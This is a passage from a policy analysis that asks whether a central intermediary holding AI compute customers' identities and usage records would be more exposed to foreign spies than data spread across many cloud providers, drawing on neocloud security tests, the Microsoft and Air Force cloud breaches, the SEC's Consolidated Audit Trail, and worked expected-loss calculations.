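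The protection from differences between holders should last longer. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that tools like Artex use the same methods against the same flaws as before, but reach more organisations and try a greater variety of routes. A provider that has repaired its known flaws and watches its network is still a hard target. Thirty providers with the same unrepaired flaw would be in much more danger than when someone had to attack them one by one.

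Tools that make attacks cheaper threaten a central body too, because a hacker can use them to try many more ways into one place. US officials now suspect China-linked hackers of using Artex against systems that the CIA and the FBI use, although it is unclear how serious those breaches were. A central body could at least spend its whole security budget on one set of systems, whereas thirty cloud providers would each have to pay to defend their own, and the small ones could afford the least.

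An intermediary might also create a new weakness shared by all the providers it serves. Storm-0940's campaign included an attack on ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their computers, and an intruder who breaks into such a supplier can use it to reach its customers. If cloud providers had to install the intermediary's software to send files and receive verdicts, a spy who controlled the intermediary might be able to reach their systems too. A plain web form would be slower, but it would give the intermediary no access to the providers' machines.

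## AI cloud providers as the present holders of customer data

Without an intermediary, AI developers' identities and workload details would stay with the companies that rent out the chips. These companies vary much more than phone carriers do. Some are among the largest in the world, while others were in an unrelated business a year or two ago, so a customer's data may be far safer with one than with another.

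### Hundreds of providers, but only a few large ones

SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and data centers, publishes a rating of AI clouds called ClusterMAX. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 providers in November 2025, including the hyperscalers. By September 2026 the list had grown to 323 (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, *ClusterMAX 3.0*, 2026). Some of that growth may come from a more thorough search by SemiAnalysis, but new companies keep entering the business. Burch and Margulies (2026), who write for an investor's research arm, give the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer as examples.

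Customers are much more concentrated than these counts suggest. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis rated 84 of the 209 providers and estimated that they covered 95 percent of the market by volume. The other 125 therefore had about 5 percent between them, or an average of

5 ÷ 125 = 0.04 percent each.

The 84 are uneven too. Burch and Margulies say that most AI compute comes from the hyperscalers and from established neoclouds such as CoreWeave. In 2025 Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* named only five companies with substantial neocloud revenue: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and OpenAI. (OpenAI is on the list because Synergy, a market-research firm, also counts some subscriptions to AI services.)

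A foreign intelligence service could therefore get data on most of the large customers by breaking into perhaps ten well-chosen companies rather than all 323, much as it could get data on most American phone users by breaking into two or three carriers.

The biggest developers also rent from several providers at once. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as neocloud customers. A thief would need every provider's records to add up everything such a developer is running, but one provider's records might be enough to learn who administers the account there, or that a large job has just started. Each additional provider also gives a thief another place to find the names of the developer's staff.

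### Neighbours in the same cloud

Engineers call a cloud provider's customers tenants, because many of them share its equipment. A large tenant may rent whole machines, called bare metal. A smaller one may get a virtual machine, which is part of a machine that behaves like a separate computer. Or it may get a container, a lighter package of software that shares more of the underlying system. Even tenants with their own machines often share the provider's network, storage and monitoring tools. Tenant isolation is the set of barriers that stops one tenant from seeing another's systems or data.

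If the barriers between customers are weak, a foreign intelligence service can spy on other customers by renting a few machines through a front company, without having to break in from outside. KYC checks could therefore protect a provider's other customers as well as help the government, if the provider carries them out properly.

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested these barriers on 32 clusters (groups of linked machines) that 25 providers supplied for the purpose. It looked for publicly known faults, some of them disclosed more than three years earlier. It told every provider what it had found and published its account at the end of August, after each provider had confirmed a fix in writing or SemiAnalysis had checked the fix itself.

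One provider gave the testers a dashboard with charts for monitoring their own machines. It showed their four machines and one that belonged to someone else. The testers reported this, looked further, and found that the dashboard separated customers only in what it displayed. A single access token (a digital pass that software presents instead of a password) could fetch usage records for every customer on the platform.

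Those customers included banks, phone companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. The testers could see how heavily customers were using their chips at that moment, how much data they had stored, and the names of their projects. For some AI models, they could see how many requests were arriving and how long the model took to start answering. They could also see the customers of resellers that rented machines from the provider. Nanos and colleagues say the provider fixed the fault within a week.

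Most of this is what an intermediary would collect as workload details:

| Information | Available with the token | Held by an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customers are | Yes | Yes |
| Project names | Yes | Perhaps |
| Use of chips | Yes, live | Yes, as totals |
| Requests to a customer's AI models | Yes | No need for them |
| Owners, identity documents and payment details | None reported | Yes |
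| Verdicts | None reported | Yes |

An ordinary customer of this provider could already have obtained much of the information that would make an intermediary worth attacking, and in finer detail. A foreign spy service could have tracked the intelligence agency's use of AI chips hour by hour, and the project names might have suggested what the agency was working on. Setting up an intermediary would not have removed these records, because the provider and its customers need them to run the machines.

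On another provider's internal network, the testers could see 532 hostnames, the labels that identify machines. Some revealed who the other customers were. The testers stopped there and told the provider. A list of hostnames is much less informative than the dashboard, but counting a single customer's hostnames would give a rough idea of the size of its cluster.

This finding may be older than the rest, because Nanos and colleagues go on to describe a similar one from November 2025 that could be the same. In April 2026 that provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a published sentence about the finding, because it might damage the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence. Customers can't count on a provider to tell them about such flaws if it doesn't want them mentioned.

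In the most serious case, a provider was running software more than two years out of date on machines that several customers shared. The testers found three possible ways for one customer to take control of another's systems. They got one to work in an afternoon and demonstrated it against a second account of their own. A prominent company that sells access to AI models was using the same machines. A spy in the testers' position might have been able to read what that company's users typed or change the answers they received. The testers had to follow up for a few months before the provider fixed the problem.

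### How far to trust the tests

The title of the August article refers to "most" neoclouds, but Nanos and colleagues describe individual cases and don't say how many of the 25 providers failed each test, which makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate. They also don't name most of the providers, so a customer can't tell whether its own provider was among them.

The 25 are not a random sample either. Each had agreed to lend SemiAnalysis a cluster, which a provider with something to hide might refuse to do. Before the 2025 round, Nanos and colleagues had also sent providers a list of what they would check, which gave them a reason to fix problems first. Some providers repaired critical flaws that they had just learned about from SemiAnalysis. The selection and the advance notice both suggest that the average provider is worse than the sample. But a test cluster may also be worse than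 what paying customers get. One provider with a badly set up network partly blamed the rush to hand over the machines.

SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions and consulting, and alarming findings probably help it sell more of both. When providers responded slowly or argued, it told their investors and their current and prospective customers about the flaws. That may have sped up the fixes, but it also makes SemiAnalysis a party to some of these disputes.

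The testers found flaws but report no theft through any of them, although a careful spy might have left no trace. The limits of the tests mainly make it uncertain how common such flaws are. The individual cases are less doubtful, because the testers saw the data and the providers fixed the flaws.

The testers' findings on routine maintenance suggest that more flaws will appear. Only a handful of the neoclouds they tested tracked security warnings automatically. The others mostly installed fixes on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Together was the only neocloud they knew of that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, whereas Microsoft and Google offer six-figure sums. But hyperscalers can also run outdated software. Microsoft's Azure cloud passed some of the minimum-version checks, but its version of the software that controls its Nvidia chips was too old.

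### Renting whole machines

The largest AI developers avoid many of these problems. According to Nanos and colleagues, these developers rent bare-metal servers and generally limit the provider's staff to read-only access. They can insist on these terms because providers badly want their business. In November 2025 the top-rated neoclouds had nearly $400 billion of contracted future revenue between them, so one large customer could be worth billions.

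Bare metal keeps other customers off a developer's machines, though not always completely, because some network cards contain a small computer whose software can survive when the provider wipes the server for the next customer. Testers found at least one machine on which a customer could have reached that computer. A careful provider would wipe it too.

Renting whole machines does much less to hide the developer's activity from the provider, which still needs records of what chips to bill for and whom to contact when something breaks. A spy who got into the provider's billing and support systems would find those records, however well the developer had protected its machines.

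### A stolen key at Microsoft

Renting only from the largest and most experienced providers might not protect a developer from hackers. Microsoft is one of those providers, and in May and June 2023 hackers read the email of senior US officials on its cloud. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was a federal panel of government and private experts.

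The hackers belonged to a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators associate with the Chinese government. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and the accounts of more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The group got in with a stolen signing key. When somebody logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token that proves who they are and signs it with a secret key so that other systems will accept it. Anyone with the key can make a token for somebody else. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw, business and government mail accepted it too, which gave the group access to essentially any account on the service, anywhere in the world.

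Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Like OPM, Microsoft weakened security to avoid interrupting a service that many people relied on.

The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff noticed odd activity on 15 June 2023, and an alert they had written went off the next day. The alert relied on a log of who had opened which emails. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid for a premium service. After the State Department warned it, Microsoft looked for other victims, and most of them learned of the theft that way.

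The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023, told the board in November that this was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly only the following March. Joyce (2024), who had sat on the board that made these criticisms, credited Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts to improve since then.

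As at OPM, the hackers may have started with technical documents. In 2021 Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had just bought, and looked for information on how Microsoft managed its cloud and checked identities. Microsoft thinks this intrusion was probably connected to the theft of the key, but has produced no specific evidence.

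The group stole email, and there is no sign that it took Azure customers' workload details. The breach is still relevant to those customers because a single key opened accounts at 22 organisations that had only their supplier in common. A hyperscaler already pools data about many customers, whether or not the government creates an intermediary. The board called cloud services a high-value target for foreign states.

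An intermediary that discussed suspicious customers over the same mail service would probably have been exposed too. Under the 2024 proposal, Raimondo's department would have received the reports on foreign training runs. The group evidently wanted to know what people in that position were writing.

The State Department caught the hackers because it could see who was opening its mail, which also suggests a safeguard. An intermediary could give each developer a log of who had opened its file and when, so that a few hundred companies would be watching for intruders alongside the intermediary's own staff. The logs would have to leave out investigations into the developer itself, or a front company could learn from its log that it was under suspicion.

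### The Air Force's Cloud One

The US Air Force spread its computing over several strong providers, which it uses through a single platform called Cloud One. The platform began in 2017 and combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet. Its uses include managing pay and personnel data, tracking munitions and collating air-defence radar. Its public portal lists 189 production systems, according to Robinson (2026) in *Hackers breached the Air Force's Cloud One platform*.

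On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, a US Air Force computing platform. The story, published in The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), relied on five anonymous sources. Staff had discovered the intrusion within roughly the past month while upgrading the system. One source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the management layer from which operators run everything else. Another called a breach there "a big deal". Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had taken anything.

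The next day the Associated Press reported a much milder version, which ABC News carried as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). The AP's anonymous source called the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any classified or mission-critical systems, and said the Pentagon had dealt with the threat. Two White House councils were still investigating. Scripps News' *Air Force cloud breach may have exposed sensitive military information* (2026) noted that officials had released no details, and Robinson cites an NBC News report in which a US official also thought sensitive information could have been exposed.

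These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Hackers could have reached the management layer for unclassified systems and caused weeks of disruption without touching anything classified. Personnel and maintenance records can be sensitive without being classified. The mild account and the claim about the control plane each come from one person, and the source of the mild account may have wanted to calm people down. Until the investigators publish something, it is safest to say that the intrusion was real but its seriousness is unknown.

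The two stories also give different dates. The Associated Press puts the intrusion in early 2026, and Reuters puts its discovery in roughly October or November. If both are right, the hackers may have gone unnoticed for more than half a year. In 2023, Cloud One's leaders had claimed a "100% success rate" against attempted intrusions.

Using four providers would have given the Air Force little protection against somebody who controlled the layer above them. Data spread over many data centers can still be pooled in practice if one set of administrators or one piece of software manages it all. The same could happen to AI developers if many small neoclouds used the same outside company to run their clusters. The count of 323 providers would then be a poor guide to how many break-ins a spy needed.

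The disruption at Cloud One also spread through the shared platform. According to The Straits Times, the Air Force could not update applications already on the platform, so staff could not install fixes for serious, newly disclosed flaws. It also stopped moving new applications there. If four separate platforms had done the same work, the Air Force could have frozen one and kept repairing the other three.

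### The customers with the least protection

Spreading customer data across providers works best for a customer that can choose a strong provider and bargain with it. A leading AI developer can demand machines that it shares with no other customer, restrict access by the provider's staff and send its own experts to inspect the arrangements. It can still suffer from a failure like Microsoft's, but it can afford to have staff monitor the logs, as the State Department did.

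Customers that rent part of a shared cluster from a minor provider are much worse off. Many of them are start-ups, universities and research institutes, which have little bargaining power and few security staff. They can't easily check how well the provider separates them from other customers. A reseller's customers may not even know whose machines they are using. A powerful organisation can end up in the same position, as the intelligence agency on the shared dashboard did, perhaps because it had to use a provider in its own country and had few to choose from.

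Most of these small customers would not appear in a compute register with a high threshold, so an intermediary would neither expose them nor help them much. If the threshold were about 760 H100s, as in the November export rule, a university that rented 64 would be far below it. A start-up with 2,000 H100s at a middling neocloud would be well above it but would have much less bargaining power than OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if an intermediary vetted that start-up, the neocloud's dashboards would still show the start-up's project names and chip usage.

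## The US stock-trading database that stopped collecting names

American securities regulators already link each investor's trades across brokers, much as a compute intermediary would link each customer's rentals across providers. Their system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), records orders and trades in stocks and options across all US markets. Its designers meant it to hold investors' identities too, but regulators have since removed the names, and the system still links each investor's trades without them.

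### Why regulators wanted one record

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell about 9 percent in under an hour, and big companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value within minutes, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, had no single record of what had happened. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) explains that brokers might split an order, combine it with others and send it to several exchanges, which made it impractical to trace the order from start to finish in the older systems.

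The oldest of those systems was the "blue sheet", a questionnaire that regulators sent to brokers on blue paper until it went electronic in the late 1980s. A broker's reply lists completed trades and the customers behind them, but not cancelled orders, so it is of little use against someone who manipulates a price by placing orders and then cancelling them. Separate audit trails covered Nasdaq shares and options, but combining them was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

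The SEC proposed a combined record within three weeks of the crash, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. It left the exchanges and FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, to build and run the system. They did not report the CAT complete until July 2024. That year it took in 154 trillion events, about ten times the number projected in the plan. The budget first approved for 2025 was $248 million, more than four times the SEC's 2016 estimate of the annual cost.

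The original plan would also have required brokers to send each customer's name, address, date of birth, Social Security number and account number, so that an investigator who found a suspicious trade could immediately identify the customer who made it. The plan kept these details in a separate database from the trades.

### The quarrel over names

Brokers objected to the collection of names from the start. When their main trade association, SIFMA, welcomed the end of the practice, it said it had expressed "strong concerns" for a decade (SIFMA, 2025). Brokers feared that a theft of data from the CAT would lead to lawsuits against them, although they didn't control the system. The American Securities Association, another industry group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).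 The association warned of state-sponsored hackers and surveillance without a warrant.

The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group, made the surveillance argument in a 2024 lawsuit for investors. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce shared the objection. When the SEC cut back the collection, she wrote that the CAT could no longer "hoover up" Americans' personal information, Markets Media reported.

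The critics could also point to a breach at the SEC itself. In 2016 hackers got into EDGAR, the system companies use to file reports with the SEC, and copied earnings announcements before they were published. The SEC disclosed the breach in September 2017, two months before the exchanges were due to start sending data to the CAT. In January 2019 the agency accused a Ukrainian hacker and several traders of using the files to trade ahead of at least 157 announcements, making at least $4.1 million.

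The EDGAR intrusion is only indirect evidence about the CAT, which the exchanges ran on different systems. The hackers wanted market news, and they are known to have reached the personal data of two people. But the intrusion shows that thieves will make an effort to steal business information that names nobody, so removing the names from a trading database doesn't make it worthless to them.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, defended the collection of names. It argued that without them the SEC would be slower to spot manipulation and find the people responsible, and that hackers could already get the same details from bank and brokerage accounts. The SEC replied that it was addressing the risk it could control, which came from the CAT itself. The reply seems right on hacking, because the brokers' copies would exist either way and a central copy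 gave thieves one more place to steal them from.

Supporters of the CAT also said that tracing abuse across firms requires a common identifier for each customer. Few critics denied this. The exchanges, FINRA and most of the brokers' groups were willing to keep such an identifier, so the dispute was largely about whether the database also needed customers' names.

### From Social Security number to customer code

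In 2020 the SEC let brokers stop sending Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. The exchanges had worked out a replacement with security experts from the brokers' side. It has four steps:

1. The broker puts the customer's Social Security number through a hash, a formula that turns it into a long string of characters. The same number always gives the same string, and nobody can run the formula backwards.
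2. The broker sends the string, separately from everything else, to an isolated subsystem of the CAT. The subsystem transforms it again into a customer code, which the broker never sees.
3. A reference database matches the customer code with the broker's own label for the account, which is not the account number.
4. The broker reports each order under the account label, and the CAT adds the customer code.

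Suppose an investor called Ana Reyes opens an account with a broker called Harbor. Her Social Security number is 000-12-3456 (invented, as no real one starts with 000). Harbor hashes it and gets a string beginning 7f3a. The subsystem has no record of this string, so it issues a new code, C-4417. Reyes later opens an account with a second broker, Summit, which uses the same formula and gets the same string. The subsystem now has that string on record, so it gives her the same code.

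One morning the trade records include these entries, all for the same company's shares:

| Time | Account label | Customer code | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Summit S-77 | C-4417 | Places order to sell 40,000 shares |
| 10:00:03 | Harbor H-201 | C-4417 | Buys 2,000 shares |
| 10:00:04 | Summit S-77 | C-4417 | Cancels the order to sell |

Harbor sees only an ordinary purchase, and Summit sees only a cancelled order. An analyst who searches for C-4417 sees both, and may suspect that the customer placed a large sell order to frighten other traders into lowering their prices, bought at the lower price, and then quickly cancelled the sell order. The analyst can then ask either broker who owns the account.

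### What a thief could learn

A thief who copied only the trade records would learn that C-4417 uses two brokers and would see every trade of hers that the CAT still holds. Since 2026, the CAT has had to keep data for only three years. The thief would not get her name, address or Social Security number, so the records would be nearly useless for opening credit cards in her name. But a rival firm or a foreign government might still pay to see how a large fund trades.

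An attacker can get from a code back to a person in several ways. The Financial Information Forum, a group of brokers, exchanges and their suppliers, pointed out that there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers. Anybody can hash all of them in advance and look up a stolen code in the resulting table. A good gaming graphics card can do the hashing in about a second.

The thief would first need the strings, which the isolated subsystem stores with the codes. The group asked for the strings to be deleted once each customer had a code. The exchanges answered that the subsystem would then not recognise 7f3a when Summit sent it, and would give Reyes a second code. The SEC sided with the exchanges, noting that only a few approved staff can get temporary access to the subsystem. Anyone who stole both the subsystem's contents and the trade records could attach Social Security numbers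 to nearly every American investor's trades. Whoever has the Equifax files could then add names to most of them.

Regulators who already know a Social Security number can enter it into the CAT's search tool and get the matching customer code. A spy with a regulator's login could do the same with a number stolen elsewhere, and might not need to break any codes. OPM's intruders got in with a contractor's password in much the same way.

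Outside information can also reveal whose code it is. A thief who broke into Harbor would learn that H-201 is Reyes, and could use the trade records to find her trades at Summit. Company executives have to report trades in their own firm's shares publicly, with the date, price and number of shares. Matching one such report to a trade in the CAT would reveal the executive's code and everything else that person had traded. So the New York Stock Exchange overstated the codes' safety when it told the SEC that they pose no privacy or cybersecurity risk. SIFMA complained that regulators, too, can follow an investor's trades indefinitely once they know the investor's code, even with no sign of wrongdoing.

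### An exemption, a deletion and a change of owner

On 10 February 2025, the SEC exempted brokers from sending the names, addresses and birth years of people with Social Security or taxpayer numbers. It reasoned that hackers had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get the names from brokers when they needed them. Brokers could choose whether to use the exemption, which didn't cover companies or most foreign investors.

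In January 2026 the SEC made the change permanent and extended it to all customers. It also approved deleting the names already stored. The exchanges expected to save $7 million to $9 million a year after spending about $5 million on the changes, which they were still making in April.

The courts have mostly dealt with who pays for the CAT. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out its funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC approved a temporary replacement in March 2026, which the American Securities Association and others challenged within days. In the civil-liberties lawsuit, the judge agreed in February 2026 to the SEC's request to keep the case on hold until mid-July. By then the CAT no longer had to collect the names that had caused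 much of the objection.

In July 2026 the American Securities Association drew a new argument from an investigation by the SEC's inspector general into leaked case files. It said the leak proved that holding personal data was a continuing risk (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). The leak came from the SEC's files, not from the CAT, so like the EDGAR intrusion it is better evidence about the agency than about the database.

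On 20 November 2026 the SEC nevertheless proposed to take over the CAT. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that 29 exchanges and associations would hand over responsibility, and that Congress, rather than the industry, would fund the system. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same trade data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal, and SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* had called for something similar. Both groups were very worried about hackers, yet they supported giving the data to the agency that lost the EDGAR files. By then, costs and accountability had become a large part of their complaint, and the database held less personal data that could be stolen. The proposal would change who owns the data but keep it pooled, as happened with the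 background-check files after the OPM breach.

### Slower answers and missing links

An investigator who wants to know who C-4417 is must now send a blue-sheet request to a broker, who has ten business days to answer. The CAT used to give the name immediately. The SEC's staff found that the delay can be material but generally doesn't impede investigations, and the exchanges thought it would rarely matter. Both supported the change and so had an interest in defending it, but they also conduct the investigations, and FINRA agreed with them.

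Besides working more slowly, regulators can no longer search the CAT for a name or an address. The SEC conceded that some searches might now require asking brokers so many questions that regulators would have to change or abandon the work.

Foreign investors are a harder problem. An investor with two passports might show one to Harbor and the other to Summit. The brokers would hash different numbers, and the CAT would issue two codes for one person. Regulators could once spot such cases by comparing names, addresses and birth years. The exchanges have told brokers which document to use, which should help, and the CAT still marks foreign customers as foreign. But the SEC admitted that losing those details could delay "swift and covert actions" to protect US markets. Asking a broker for a name also alerts the broker to a regulator's interest, whereas searching the CAT did not.

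The change has moved some of the risk to an older and probably less secure channel. With no names in the CAT, regulators may send more blue-sheet requests, and the replies contain customers' names and unencrypted Social Security numbers. An industry commenter told the SEC that one reply could include tens or hundreds of thousands of these numbers. The SEC would like a narrower system that returns only the details of the accounts a regulator asks about, and FINRA is considering how to build one.

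### A compute register without names

A compute intermediary could copy the CAT's basic design. Suppose again that a company splits its rentals among three data centers to stay under the threshold in the November export rule. Each provider would hash the company's registration number and send the result to a separate office, which would issue the same code, K-12, for all three. The intermediary's usage records would show K-12 three times, with the combined total but no name. An analyst who found the total suspicious would ask one of the providers who the customer was.

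Waiting ten business days for the answer would be tolerable in many cases, because that is about a sixth of a 90-day training run and the provider can cut off the customer when the answer comes. With a few hundred large customers, the intermediary could also reasonably demand a reply the next day.

The codes would only link rentals made under the same registration number. If the company used three subsidiaries, it would get three codes, just as an investor with two passports may get two. To link the subsidiaries, somebody would have to read names and ownership papers and trace each one to its parent before issuing a code. The intermediary could have one office do this work and another keep the usage records, so that a thief would have to break into both. As at Equifax, the division would give little protection if one set of passwords opened both.

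Hashing also protects companies less well than people. Perhaps a few thousand companies worldwide might rent chips on this scale, and their registration numbers are mostly public. A thief who knew the formula could hash the whole list almost instantly and match each code to a company. The office that issued the codes would need to add a secret key to the formula and store it separately from the usage records.

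The CAT has a similar weakness. The January 2026 order removed companies' names but kept their legal entity identifiers, which anyone can look up in a public directory. According to the exchanges' figures, about 74,000 of the 4.4 million companies in the CAT had one. Anyone who stole the reference database could use the directory to identify those companies.

Even with good codes, usage alone might identify some customers. Suppose the records give the chip type (five kinds), the region (20 of them) and the size of the rental (ten bands). That makes

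5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 combinations.

If 4.4 million companies were spread evenly over the combinations, each combination would contain 4,400 companies. With 500 compute customers, about 60 percent would be the only one in their combination. A thief would still need another source to learn which company fitted a combination, but the largest developers announce their data centers and often the number of chips in them, so an entry for 100,000 chips at an announced site would identify the developer. A start-up with 2,000 chips in a busy region would be much harder to identify. The intermediary could hide large customers slightly better by storing only a running total for each code, without the location, but it would still be easy to guess whose totals were the biggest.

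A foreign intelligence service could recognise its own front companies even more easily, because it knows exactly what they rented and when. If the stolen usage records also contained the verdicts, it could identify K-12 by its chip-hours and see whether the company was under review. To prevent this, the intermediary would have to keep verdicts in a separate file, with different codes and no usage data.

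## One pool or many holders

Four of the six cases below involve pooled data, and two involve data dispersed over many holders.

| Case | Pooled or dispersed | Attacker | Main failure | Evidence of use | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM background files | Pooled | China, according to US officials | Password-only logins, one of them stolen from a contractor | Mostly unnamed officials' suspicions | Defense Department took over; files still pooled |
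| Equifax | Pooled | Four Chinese officers, according to an untested indictment | Unrepaired website and stored passwords | None known | Outside assessments and $1.5 billion of spending |
| Identity documents at IDScan, Sumsub, Coinbase and Discord | Pooled | Mostly criminals | Old documents kept; support staff bribed or hacked | Licences on sale; Coinbase customers defrauded | Tighter client connections at IDScan; Discord dropped a contractor |
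| Phone companies | Dispersed | Chinese state hackers | Old flaws left open on many networks | Hackers looked up whom the US suspected, according to the FBI | Each carrier cleaned up separately |
| AI clouds | Dispersed | Testers, not thieves | Weak tenant isolation and outdated software | No known theft | Providers fixed what the testers reported |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Pooled | None known | Collected names it could do without | None known | Names deleted, customer codes kept |

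The intruders mostly used stolen logins, bribed staff and published flaws, and rarely needed a new technique. Many of them stayed for months. Poor maintenance left data exposed whether it was pooled or dispersed.

The cases differ more in how far a single break-in reached. At OPM, hackers used one contractor's password to reach files on 21.5 million people. The phone hackers had to break into each carrier separately, which slowed them down but didn't stop them.

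### Famous breaches are a biased sample

Intruders breached three of the four kinds of pool in the table, but that is almost no evidence of how often pools fail. OPM and Equifax are famous because they lost so much data. If 1,000 organisations held large central stores and 1 percent of them suffered a breach each year, news reports would cover those ten and leave out the other 990.

The record may also make dispersed holders look safer than they are, because a small company may not notice a theft, and newspapers may never report it.

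Better statistics would help, but existing analyses disagree even on the basic trend in how often breaches happen, as *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes. *SoK*, by Woods and Böhme, shows that simple correlations between security and harm can be spurious. For instance, an organisation with more to lose may buy more security and also attract more attacks, which would make it look as if security caused breaches.

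Nobody can therefore look up the chance of a breach at a compute intermediary, but we can still work out how low it would have to be.

### Twenty providers against one pool

Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty cloud providers each hold a twentieth of the customers' files and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a breach in a given year. Count the loss of the full set as 1. An intermediary holding every file would lose all of them or none, so its expected loss would equal its chance of a breach. The intermediary would therefore be safer if that chance were lower than the providers' combined expected loss.

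If the harm grows in proportion to the share stolen, each breach costs 1/20, and the providers' expected loss is

20 × 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.05.

The pool breaks even with twenty separate providers if its yearly chance of a breach is 5 percent, so it only has to be as safe as a typical provider. With twenty providers, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, so small thefts would be routine. The pool would lose nothing in most years, but a single breach would expose the whole register. A government that could tolerate losing a twentieth of the register, but not all of it, should prefer to spread the records among providers, even though the average loss is the same.

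Proportional harm is a poor fit for records that are worth more when joined. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, argue that the value of breaching a system grows faster than its number of users. One simple version is to let harm grow with the square of the share, because twice as many files contain about four times as many pairs to compare. Losing one provider then costs only 1/400. The expected loss takes four steps:

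1. The number of providers breached in a year, k, averages 20 × 0.05 = 1.
2. Its variance, a measure of how much it spreads around that average, is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95.
3. The average of k² is the variance plus the square of the average, or 0.95 + 1 = 1.95.
4. The harm is (k/20)², which is k²/400, so the expected loss is 1.95/400 ≈ 0.0049.

The pool now breaks even at about half a percent a year, which means it has to be ten times safer than each provider.

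The square is a guess. It fits ownership and usage records, where an analyst gains by connecting one company's scattered rentals. It fits verdicts less well, because a spy who wants to know which of ten front companies are under suspicion would get roughly half the answers from half the files. For verdicts, the harm probably grows roughly in proportion to the number of files.

Now add a 2 percent chance that a single campaign takes all twenty providers in the same year. The expected loss becomes

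0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0049 ≈ 0.025,

and the pool breaks even at about 2.5 percent. It has to be only twice as safe as a provider's ordinary 5 percent.

About four-fifths of that loss comes from the campaign. Halving every provider's own 5 percent would reduce the total only to 2.2 percent, while halving the chance of the campaign would reduce it to 1.5 percent. The argument for dispersal therefore depends much more on how likely a common-mode failure is than on how good the average provider is.

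There is some reason to worry that a single flaw could expose several AI providers. CISA (2025) describes Chinese state hackers exploiting phone companies' large backbone routers, and AI clouds also share equipment, since most run Nvidia's chips and software. Nanos and colleagues used the same flaw in Nvidia's container software, public since 2025 and long since fixed, to break out of a container at several providers and take control of the virtual machine around it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so they did not show a complete failure of isolation.

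A campaign that breaches every provider is an extreme case. If a few providers were as alert as T-Mobile, a campaign might take only 80 percent of the files. The loss would then be 0.8² = 0.64 instead of 1, and the pool would break even at about 1.8 percent.

The calculation also assumes that one thief carries out all the year's thefts and combines the stolen data. If a different thief carried out each breach and none of them shared data, the expected loss without a campaign would be 20 × 0.05 × 1/400 = 0.0025, half the earlier figure. But a patient intelligence service could also combine data stolen in different years. Over ten years, each provider would have a 40 percent chance of at least one breach, and the expected loss from combining everything would reach 0.17. A pool would have the same expected loss if its chance of a breach were 1.9 percent each year, nearly four times the one-year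 break-even. Combining data across years matters for ownership records, which can stay accurate for a decade, but hardly at all for training schedules.

### When the providers keep their copies

So far the comparison has been between one arrangement and the other. An intermediary might instead collect copies of files that the providers also keep. Call the pool's chance of a breach q and the expected loss from the providers' copies D. With probability q, the pool loses everything, which costs 1. With probability 1 − q it doesn't, and the expected loss from the providers is still D. Keeping both copies therefore costs

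q + (1 − q)D = D + q(1 − D).

The extra term, q(1 − D), is positive whenever q is above 0 and D is below 1, so a second copy always adds risk, however good the intermediary's security is. With D at 0.0248, as in the campaign example, and only a 1 percent chance that the pool is breached, the total is 0.0345, 39 percent more than the providers' loss alone.

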